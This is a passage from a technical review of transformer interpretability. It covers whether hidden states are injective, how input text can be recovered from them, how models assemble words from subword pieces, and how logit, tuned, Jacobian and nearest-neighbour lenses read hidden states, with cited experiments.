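The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. A transformer's operations are smooth enough (analytic, in mathematical terms) that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights that gives a nonzero distance rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, these weights can switch off the blocks and give the two tokens different embedding rows. If they first differ at an earlier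 position, the weights can make an attention head copy from that position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state. The proof then shows that gradient descent cannot shrink a region of possible weights to a set with no volume, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

The theorem assumes activation functions without sharp corners and plain gradient descent, while large models usually train with Adam. It also assumes exact real numbers. Each hidden state in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so it takes up 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. Specifying any possible prompt of 1,024 tokens from the model's vocabulary takes about 16,000 bits. There are more such prompts than possible states, so at that precision some prompts must share a state. But nearly all of these prompts are random strings of tokens, so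 this is only weak evidence about whether ordinary texts share states.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in practice. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions.

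The SipIt algorithm recovers the exact input text from hidden states, one token at a time from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus a candidate for the next one, and keeps the candidate whose hidden state matches the observed one. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order.

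SipIt needs the hidden states at every position, so at each step it only has to identify one token from a state that the token contributed to directly. This is much easier than recovering the prompt from the last state alone, where a naive search would have to consider about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The theorem implies that the right prompt is almost certainly unique, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding it efficiently to future work.

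Even with all positions available, recovering the prompt depends on the search method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also worked through GPT-2's last-layer states from left to right. At each position, they adjusted an artificial input vector until it produced nearly the right hidden state, then looked for the matching token among the nearest rows of the embedding table. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with their standard setting, and 97.5% with twice as many adjustment steps and five times as many candidate tokens.

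Most errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the embedding table, where the rows for frequent function words lie close together, so a small error leads to the wrong row. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. On 100 of the same prompts, SipIt recovered everything, so the information was in the hidden states even where the other method failed.

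### Present, readable and used

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the reason cannot be that the information is missing. This is true only in the weak sense that a unique hidden state determines every fact about its prompt, just as a unique row of the embedding table determines every fact about its token. For example, the hidden state determines how many of the prompt's words rhyme, but a separate program would have to work out the answer.

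Injectivity also holds for an untrained model with random weights, so it can't show what a model has learned. Training changes which information is easy to extract, and better evidence of that comes from simple extraction methods, such as the linear map that recovers BERT's tokens and the classifiers that separate noun and verb uses of "walk".

Showing that the model uses the information requires changing the hidden state, as with the edited rows for "winter". The rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet are very easy to read because they dominate any comparison by cosine similarity, but removing one hardly affects the predictions. In a broader test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed a hidden state into fewer dimensions, put a reconstruction of it back into the model, and measured how much the predictions changed. The same amount of compression had a similar effect in transformers and Mamba models,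 except in Mamba's last layer, which was more sensitive. The unequal spread of variance in transformers therefore doesn't seem to mean that they use less of the space.

There is less direct evidence that the model uses the difference between "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb. The unembedding amplifies the general difference between nouns and verbs, which suggests that this difference affects the next-token scores. But Houghton and colleagues measured the hidden states without altering them, so their results do not show whether removing the part specific to "walk" as a verb would change the words the model predicts.

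## How the first blocks turn word pieces into words

The tokenizer for Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The embedding table has a row for each piece but none for the word. Giving every rare word its own row would fill the table with undertrained embeddings, so the model has to compute the word's meaning from its pieces each time they occur. Researchers call this process detokenization.

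In a decoder-only model, the position of "astern" is the first with access to all four pieces of "northeastern". If the model forms a single vector for the word, that vector must be a hidden state at this position or a later one. It counts as contextual even if the word means the same thing in every text, because "astern" would have a different hidden state after other pieces. A common word such as "river" usually has its own row in the embedding matrix, so the model doesn't need to combine pieces.

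This makes it harder to say where the input representation ends. If the term means the vector that identifies a word before the rest of the text affects it, "river" has one at layer 0, but "northeastern" doesn't have one until a later layer.

### Whole words at the last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the hidden state at a word's last piece stands for the whole word. They ran Llama 2 7B on ordinary text, then substituted that hidden state for an input embedding in a new prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces of the original word 64% of the time. About 23% of the words could not be recovered from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's "inner lexicon" may lack these words. However, the test puts a hidden state at layer 0, where the model never received one in training,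 so some failures may come from the method.

They also split single-token words, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and checked whether the table row closest to the hidden state at "ing" was the one for "eating". It was for 85% of words. Removing the few MLP outputs that pointed to that row lowered the figure to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. This result is partly built into the procedure, because removing vectors that point towards "eating" moves the hidden state away from "eating". A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When country names were split in two, Llama 2 named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, and removing those that pointed to the country's name lowered it to 41%.

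A hidden state of this kind can become a row in the embedding table. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a rotation from hidden states to input embeddings on the existing vocabulary, applied it to the hidden states of words split into several pieces, and added the results as new rows. They made new output vectors in the same way and trained only a small correction shared by all the new entries. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. When they instead made each new row by averaging the rows of the word's pieces, accuracy was 47.3%. The gap between the two methods was far larger in Arabic, at 53.2% against 21.1%. The hidden state at the last piece therefore contains much information that an average of the pieces' input embeddings lacks.

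The individual pieces become harder to read from the hidden state at the last piece, even as the whole word becomes easier to read there. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to predict the token at a hidden state's own position and the tokens just before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B at the last token of a word in several pieces or a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other positions.

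Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure", although Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the hidden state still determines the earlier tokens. Erasure is also a poor way to identify individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the words that Llama 2 treats as units, the list contained fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in their test articles.

Before a model can combine pieces, attention has to find the ones that belong together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied this step in the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's row, so the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ splits into separate terms. If $e_i$ is the token's row, $p_i$ the position vector, and $W_{QK}$ the head's combined query and key matrix, then, leaving out normalization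 and constant terms,

$$(e_i + p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W_{QK} e_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} p_j^\top + e_i W_{QK} p_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} e_j^\top$$

The first term depends only on which two tokens are involved. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated this term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. In two of the first layer's twelve heads, "sap" scored highest, giving "sapiens". One of these heads ranked "Al" second, as in "Aliens", and also matched "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The rows of the input table therefore already hold information about which pieces go together, in a form that the first attention layer can use. The second term favours nearby positions, as does one of the constant terms.

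This accounts for only part of detokenization, as Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge. It explains how a head finds a matching piece, but not what the model then does with it, or why a word that is already complete doesn't merge with the one before it.

### Building "poor" from "po" and "or"

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) aims to separate finding a word's pieces from combining them. This requires a reference for the finished vector, so the paper artificially splits English words that have a single token. Llama 2 7B can process "poor" as one token or as "po" and "or", and the intact version provides the reference. The paper's canonicity score is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state of the intact word, both taken after the second-to-last block.

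Because cosine similarity can be misleading in upper layers, Busigin and Pinter checked the score against the model's predictions. The most likely next token after a split word matched the one after the intact word for 78% of splits in the top fifth by score and 24% in the bottom fifth.

Two ways of splitting "advanced" show what a low score means in practice. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". It fails similarly after "show" and "n", predicting "ights". A reader would find "advance" and "d" the more natural split of "advanced", but that is the one that fails, so detokenization evidently doesn't depend on cutting words at meaningful boundaries.

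Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of split words that share one piece. Each pair has one word that the model reconstructs well and one that it reconstructs badly:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Score | Failed split | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | po + or | 0.91 | err + or | 0.48 |
| first | fo + lder | 0.94 | fo + od | 0.51 |

They used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. Here they copied the output of one part of a block, at the last piece, from the successful run into the failed run. If $s$ is the similarity to the intact form of the *successful* word, the share of the gap that the patch closes is

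$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}} - s_{\text{failed}}}$$

A patch from "po + or" into "err + or" therefore tests whether the model builds "poor" from the text "error". It does not repair "error".

In this pair, the last piece is "or" both times, so the two runs have the same input embedding at that position. Any difference between their hidden states there must come from "po" or "err", and only attention can carry information from those pieces. Busigin and Pinter number layers from zero, so their "Layer 1" is the second block. Patching this block's attention output raised average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, which closed 53% of the gap to the successful splits, at 0.91. This was more than patching any other single part of the network achieved. The model's most likely next token matched the one for the intact successful word in 28% of cases, up from 3.5%.

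Attention also carries information between ordinary words, so the researchers repeated the patch with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6% of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 51% for split words, on a measure that suits both cases.

The pair "fo + lder" and "fo + od" reverses the arrangement, so the first piece is now the same. Attention therefore carries nearly the same information from it in both runs, and the second block's attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Patching this output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the same block's MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the last piece.

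The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so adding them doesn't give a complete explanation. The evidence for attention is also less ambiguous than the evidence for the MLP. An MLP output from "fo + lder" reflects the piece "lder" as well as its combination with "fo", so some of the 53% may come from "lder" alone. Patching in MLP outputs from unrelated words closed 12% of the gap, but those words ended in other pieces, so this control doesn't rule out an effect of "lder" alone.

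Attention makes a small contribution to the word's representation. Three of the 32 heads in the second block account for most of the effect, and their outputs point only slightly towards the intact word's row in the embedding table (average cosine similarity 0.05). The MLPs contribute more. Removing the second block's MLP output at the last piece lowered the average score of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, while removing any MLP output after the fourth block made little difference.

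Kaplan and colleagues described the MLPs as retrieving words from a store. Busigin and Pinter argue against a lookup because the score changed smoothly, with no threshold, when they multiplied the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 4. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Scaling a vector retrieved from a store would probably also have a gradual effect, so the experiment does not rule out retrieval.

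### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more blocks to process, but the number of blocks doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole hidden state at the last piece after each block and recorded the first block at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, this was the third block for two-piece words and the seventh for six-piece words. Most of the increase was between two-piece and three-piece words.

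In longer words, the middle pieces pass information from the first piece to later ones. For the split "ant + ic + ipa + tion", attention can move information from "ant" to "ic" in one block and from "ic" to a later piece in the next. When the researchers replaced the hidden states at the middle pieces with those from a failed word, the last piece's score fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The replaced positions held the same tokens in both words, so the drop must come from the information those positions had received from the first piece.

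Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and MLPs in all twelve models they tested, but the number of blocks varied widely. In the table, the first block is block 1.

| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed after two blocks (two pieces) | Blocks to close 80% (two pieces) | Blocks to close 80% (four pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-J 6B, three Pythia models | 52–83% | 2–4 | 6–7 |
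| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 51% | 6 | 18 |
| Learned position vectors | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, OPT 1.3B and 6.7B | 2–26% | 6–11 | 12–18 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi both give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. ALiBi does this by lowering attention scores in proportion to the distance. In models with learned position vectors, a head has to work out the distance from two absolute positions. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this is why these models need more blocks, since a head in the second block can't yet pick out the previous token sharply. They have not tested this explanation.

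Neither size nor training data explains the difference. Both groups include models with about one billion and about six billion parameters. GPT-Neo 1.3B and Pythia-1B are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile, but copying the state after two blocks closed 4% of the gap in one and 60% in the other. Still, no two of the twelve models differ only in position encoding, and the models with learned vectors come from just three families. Training the same model with each kind of encoding would provide much stronger evidence.

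All of these results concern English words that have their own token, which the tokenizer would not normally split. Rare words and names that are always split have no single-token version to compare against. The experiments of Kaplan and colleagues do cover such words and suggest that models build a usable vector for most of them, but they don't show that the second block has the same role for them.

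### Whether the first MLP belongs to the embedding

In Llama 2 7B, patching the first block's outputs between "po + or" and "err + or" had no effect, so the block had not yet brought over any usable information from the first piece. But removing its MLP output at the last piece did about as much damage as removing the second block's. The first MLP seems to process each token mostly on its own, and later blocks depend on the result.

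Researchers had already proposed treating this output as the real embedding in GPT-2. In the forum discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a commenter wrote with "medium confidence" that GPT-2's first attention layer does little and that its first MLP contains most of the information about each token. The main evidence was that removing this MLP ruins the model's performance, while removing any other MLP does not. The commenter had not checked whether this holds across GPT-2 sizes.

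McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, turned the idea into a definition. Their "effective embedding" of a token $v$ is the output of the first MLP with attention switched off:

$$E^*[v] = \text{FFN}^1(W_E[v])$$

Each token has one such vector, which is the same in every text, like a row of the embedding table. But the model computes this vector during a run and doesn't store it.

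In support, McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 3,000 documents and subtracted each token's original row from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The average loss improved very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later blocks evidently don't need the original row, since the first block has already passed on what they use. The loss may have improved because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so whatever remains of a token's row in the last hidden state raises the score for repeating that token, which is usually wrong.

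Tying may also explain why GPT-2 needs this step. Lopardo and colleagues found that the rows of tied tables resemble output vectors. The first MLP could convert these rows into something more useful to the blocks. But tying can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 7B has separate input and output tables and also depends heavily on its first MLP.

The effective embedding has helped predict what attention heads do. McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the scores of words that have already appeared. They calculated from the weights alone that, for 85% of the vocabulary, a token would be among the ten whose scores fall most when the head attends to it. In real text, this happened in 78% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

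In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used the same vectors to study heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models. They also trained a linear probe on the effective embeddings of numbers in Pythia-1.4B to predict the last digit. The probe also gave the right position for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as 2 for "February" and "second".

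Pythia is the clearest case for the proposal because its attention and MLP run side by side on the same input, as they do in GPT-J. The first MLP therefore receives only the token's row, and its output for that token is the same in every text. In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP comes after attention, so its input can include context. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's first attention layer already matches "iens" with "sap", so this kind of context could reach the first MLP. The effect on whole words is probably small, at least in the larger versions of GPT-2, where copying the hidden state after two blocks closed only 2% of the gap.

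Researchers who analyse attention heads from their weights can include the first MLP or leave it out. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses weights to identify heads that perform operations such as naming a country's capital. It defines its method with the plain embedding table and lists Gould and colleagues' use of the first MLP as a variation.

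The proposal does not fit real hidden states well. McDougall and colleagues took the vectors from which their GPT-2 head computes its attention, and kept only the component along each token's effective embedding. The head's attention to the tokens that mattered most fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. With a different substitute, the vector that reaches the head when each token can attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker, the median drop was 0.06.

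This second vector contains nothing from the surrounding words either, but it has passed through ten blocks instead of one. Blocks after the first therefore continue to process a token's own information. If the first MLP's output counts as part of the embedding because it doesn't depend on context, then by the same argument a context-free vector at any depth should count too.

The effective embedding doesn't help with split words, because it gives "or" the same vector after "po" as after "err" and so can't distinguish "poor" from "error". To distinguish them, a table would need entries for sequences of tokens, like the rows that Kaplan and colleagues added to Llama 2 or the extra tables in LongCat-Flash-Lite.

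## Reading hidden states by comparing them with token vectors

A hidden state is a list of numbers without labels. Each row of the embedding table and each column of the unembedding is a vector of the same length that belongs to a known token, so researchers can describe a hidden state by listing the tokens whose vectors it most resembles. This works only if a direction that represents a token in one of these tables also represents that token partway through the network.

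### Three formulas and what they assume

The simplest version compares the hidden state with the input table. Each token $v$ gets the score

$$s_v = \cos\big(x_i^l,\; W_E[v]\big)$$

and the highest-scoring tokens become the description. The method assumes that the blocks keep information about a token in the directions that the input table uses. At layer 0 of a model without position vectors, the top token is always the input token itself. Nothing guarantees that later blocks keep to the same directions.

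The logit lens uses the unembedding instead. If $\Delta_i^k$ is what block $k$ adds at position $i$, the last hidden state is

$$x_i^L = x_i^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \Delta_i^k$$

The logit lens drops the sum and decodes $x_i^l$ as if the model had stopped there:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_i^l) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x_i^l)\, W_U\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalization step. The method assumes that layer $l$ already uses the coordinates of the last layer, and that the unembedding doesn't depend on anything the remaining blocks always add.

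The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the largest GPT-2 model. The early layers decoded to nonsense or rough guesses, and later layers gradually approached the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor" and the final prediction was "oregressive".

A model could rotate its vectors before every block and still do the same computation, but the lens would then produce nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its vectors this way. Each block adds to the vector it received, so the coordinates stay the same by default, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

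The post also reported that GPT-2 seemed to discard its input immediately, since the input token almost never ranked first in the readouts after the first block. An addendum qualified this by noting that the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among some 50,000 vocabulary entries, and that the rare word "plasma" stayed remarkably high. Work by McDougall and colleagues on GPT-2 Small suggests a possible explanation. If the first MLP writes the token's identity into new directions, the information survives but mostly can't be detected by comparison with the original embedding rows.

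The logit lens works much less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found no sensible predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its predictions in most layers differed from the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model.

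Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_i^l) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x_i^l A_l + b_l)\, W_U\big)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the remaining blocks add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ converts layer $l$'s coordinates into the last layer's. Training adjusts both to match the lens's prediction as closely as possible to the model's final one, while the model stays fixed. If $A_l$ is the identity matrix and $b_l$ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The tuned lens can therefore handle layers that use different coordinates, as long as a linear map can convert between them.

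Belrose and colleagues found that the coordinates do change between layers. In Pythia-12B, the pattern of variation among hidden states changed steadily with depth. A correction trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, but it worked less well on layers where this pattern differed more from the original layer's.

They also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. In Pythia-410M, they found the directions in layer 18 that most affected the lens's output, then erased each from the hidden states and measured the change in the model's output. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This shows that the lens reads directions that affect the model's output, but not that the word at the top of the lens's list is a step in the model's computation.

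A tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final prediction, so it can miss what the middle layers represent. At layer 0, the vector contains no context, so the lens can at best learn which tokens usually follow the current one. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues trained such lenses on GPT-2 in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) and found that predictions from the earliest layers stayed furthest from the final ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, they also found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not always the best places to change it.

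The newer Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with a measured one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic calculated how a small change to a hidden state would affect the last hidden state at the same and later positions. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^L}{\partial x_t^l}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

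The lens applies $J_l$ to a hidden state and decodes the result with the unembedding. This identifies words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later. The method doesn't require shared coordinates, but it relies on an average linear effect being a fair summary of many different contexts.

The choice of lens matters for editing hidden states as well as reading them. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-4B-it, adding the logit lens's direction for a word at one position sets what the model outputs there, while adding the Jacobian lens's direction changes what later positions read from that position.

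Even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth. Lenses that decode through the unembedding therefore give little information about the layers closest to the input table.

### Why the two tables can disagree

In a tied model, the input comparison and the logit lens use the same token vectors. Apart from normalization, they differ only in that the logit lens takes a dot product, which favours longer vectors, while the input comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. In an untied model, the two methods can give entirely different results.

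Suppose an untied model has two dimensions and no normalization, and "Obama" often follows "Barack" in its training text. Suppose also that we want to read the vector (3, 1), which is the input row for "Barack".

| Token | Input row | Output vector | Cosine with input row | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| Obama | (−1, 3) | (2, 1) | 0 | 7 |

Comparing the vector with the input table gives "Barack", and comparing it with the unembedding gives "Obama". Both results are right, since the vector came from "Barack" and gives "Obama" the highest score as the next token. If the model also used its input rows as its unembedding, the scores would be 10 for "Barack" and 0 for "Obama", so the logit lens would return the input token too.

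Something like this happens in real tied models. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M.

In untied models, a token's input and output vectors are almost perpendicular. Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. A linear map fitted to the input and output tables reveals a moderate resemblance, so they share some structure that a direct comparison can't detect.

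*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) treats input rows, output vectors and the features computed by the blocks as sharing one supply of nearly perpendicular directions, which grows very quickly with the width of the model. A hidden state therefore has room for a component along one token's input row and another along a different token's output vector, and comparing the state with either table detects only that table's component.

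### Reading weights in the same way

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied the same idea to a model's weights, which meant they could interpret most of a model without running it. They worked mainly with GPT-2, whose single table made the choice between input and output vectors unnecessary. For an attention head, they computed

$$W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_E^\top$$

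The entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ estimates how much the head raises the score of $b$ when it attends to $a$. In GPT-2 medium, the highest-scoring pairs for some heads had a clear theme, such as geography, gender or parts of words. The researchers picked these heads by hand from the model's 384, so the examples don't show how common such heads are.

Another of their tests did not require anyone to judge word lists. They converted the weights of two BERT models, trained from different random starting weights, into scores over the shared vocabulary. Layers at the same depth in the two models then matched each other. Without the conversion, the matches looked random, as expected for models with unrelated coordinates.

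For an untied model, the corresponding formula is $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, with input rows on the reading side and output vectors on the writing side. But only the first block reads input rows directly, while a head in the middle of the network reads hidden states that may fit neither table well. In their study of how GPT-2 joins word pieces, Kamoda and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the input rows to the first layer's heads.

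### Comparing with words in sentences

If a hidden state depends on context, it may be better to compare it with other hidden states than with either table. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *LATENTLENS*. They ran about three million short image descriptions through a language model and stored hidden states from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per token in each layer. To describe a new vector, the method finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words and the descriptions they came from. For example, it might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

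They tested it on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An image network produces one vector for each patch of the image, and a small connector network converts these vectors to the width of the language model. They built nine such models from three language models and three image networks, training only the connector, and also tested six existing ones.

An image patch has no correct token, so the researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each patch's vector was interpretable. GPT-5 received the image with the patch outlined in red, along with the top five words from one method. It counted the vector as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the patch, a related concept, or something elsewhere in the image.

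Across models and layers, the judge accepted an average of 68% of the vectors with LatentLens, 32% with the input table and 24% with the logit lens. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4% of these cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

The standard is lenient, since one loosely related word out of five is enough. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the 68%, because the same judge scored all three. However, part of LatentLens's lead may come from its better word list. Its candidates were words from image descriptions, while the other methods' candidates were the whole vocabulary, which includes code and word fragments. But the list can't produce high scores alone, since LatentLens scored about 12% on one model after only 100 steps of connector training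 and later reached over 70% on the same model.

The input table's results depended heavily on the language model. It made 34% to 62% of vectors interpretable in the models built on OLMo, but less than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The logit lens was poor in early layers everywhere and reached 60% to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. The tuned lens did not help:

| Language model | Image network | LatentLens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
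|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | CLIP | 72.3% | 25.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | SigLIP | 74.3% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | DINOv2 | 77.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | SigLIP | 62.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

These two lenses can score low without failing, because they predict what comes next, while the judge scored them on what was in the patch. For a test image containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which would be reasonable continuations of the word.

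LatentLens scores dropped sharply in some layers of three of the existing models. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced this to a few stored states that were the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the image showed. Standardizing each dimension, much as Timkey and van Schijndel recommended for text, restored the scores to roughly 50% to 80% in all layers.

The study didn't measure how well the method describes hidden states at text positions. For these, the nearest stored state might often belong to the same token in a similar sentence, which would be correct but tell a reader of the text little new. The results show that a poor match with both token tables is weak evidence that a vector has no readable content. They don't show whether the model uses any readable content it has. Krojer and colleagues tried removing interpretable and uninterpretable image vectors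 to compare the effects on captions, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

### Input vectors that belong to no token

Image vectors enter the network at layer 0, where a text token's row would enter, but Krojer and colleagues found that the vectors the connector produces mostly don't resemble such rows. In the model built from OLMo and SigLIP, most of the stored states closest to the layer 0 image vectors came from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, most came from layer 16, and in the existing model Qwen2-VL, most came from layer 4. Even the OLMo input rows nearest to the image vectors had cosine similarities with them of only about 0.07 to 0.15, much lower than the stored states had.

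They suggest that the image network has already combined each patch with its surroundings, much as early blocks do for text. In support, they note that image vectors change little as they pass through the language model. Their cosine similarity with their layer 0 version often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

The length of the vectors may explain much of this stability. Image vectors were often ten to a hundred times as long as text vectors. Suppose a block adds a perpendicular vector of length 2. The cosine similarity between the original vector and the result is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ for a text vector of length 1, but 0.9998 for an image vector of length 100. The blocks may therefore process image vectors as much as any others and still barely change their direction. This would also explain why image vectors in Qwen2 with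 SigLIP stayed closest to layer 16 at every depth, but not why they resembled middle layers when they entered the model.

The resemblance to words also depends on the task the connector was trained on. When Krojer and colleagues trained it on questions about where an object was, with only "top" or "bottom" as answers, interpretability fell by more than 30 percentage points. The remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background".

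Soft prompts are another kind of input without a token. They are vectors placed before the text and trained to make a fixed model perform a task. According to Krojer and colleagues, Lester and colleagues (2021) found that some soft prompts had interpretable neighbours in the embedding table, though these were generic words only broadly related to the task. Bailey and colleagues (2023) disputed that soft prompts are word-like at all.

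A small experiment shows that an input vector can produce the prediction for one word while staying closest to another word's vector. In *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, a blogger gave ModernBERT-large the sentence "The animal that says bark is a ____" and used gradient descent to adjust the input vectors, but not the model, until the prediction matched the one for an animal that says "neigh". The vector for "bark" moved only 0.8 units, although the token vector for "neigh" was about 2.5 away. Even after 10,000 steps, the nearest token vector was still the one for "bark".

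The method also worked from random starting vectors that resembled the table only in their overall spread. None of these vectors moved far enough to change its nearest token in ModernBERT, while in Llama-3.2-1B the nearest tokens changed to nonsensical ones. Evidently, many different inputs can produce nearly the same prediction, and most of those inputs have no readable neighbours.

Słowikowski and Majewski also adjusted artificial input vectors, but they usually recovered the right token from the nearest rows. They were trying to match a complete hidden state at one position, which restricts the input vector much more than a single prediction restricts the vectors for a whole sentence.

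In latent reasoning, the model feeds a hidden state back as the next input vector without first choosing a token. Krojer and colleagues suggested using LatentLens for this but didn't test it. Kaplan and colleagues did something similar with Llama 2, which worked best with hidden states from fairly early layers. A last-layer state is probably harder to reuse in an untied model, because it has to match the output vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to the input rows. Training the model to accept such states could overcome this.

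### What the first block accepts

The first block normalizes whatever vector it receives and multiplies it by learned matrices, so any vector of the right width will produce an output, whether or not it came from the embedding table. Whether the output is useful depends on whether the vector has components in directions that the blocks respond to. The blocks learn those responses from training on text, but vectors other than the table's rows can also trigger them.

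"Enters at layer 0" describes where a vector joins the computation, while "is a token's learned row" describes where it came from:

| Vector at layer 0 | Source | Same whenever it is used? |
|---|---|---|
| Token's row alone | embedding table | yes |
| Row plus position vector (GPT-2) | two learned tables | no, varies with position |
| Row averaged with sequence rows (LongCat-Flash-Lite) | several learned tables | no, varies with the preceding tokens |
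| Soft prompt | training on a task | yes |
| Image patch | image network and connector | no, varies with the image |
| Hidden state fed back | the model's own blocks | no, varies with the earlier text |

Only the vector in the first row of this table is an input embedding in the strict sense. A soft prompt is just as fixed, but it is trained on one task rather than on every occurrence of a token. An image vector can already contain information about its surroundings when it enters the language model, so context found in a layer 0 vector of a vision-language model doesn't necessarily come from the embedding table.

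## How context dependence complicates interpretation

A word has a different hidden state in every sentence. A researcher studying how a model's blocks represent "bank" therefore has to choose which sentences to use, then work out whether a result comes from the word, the sentences or the method.

### Choosing the sentences

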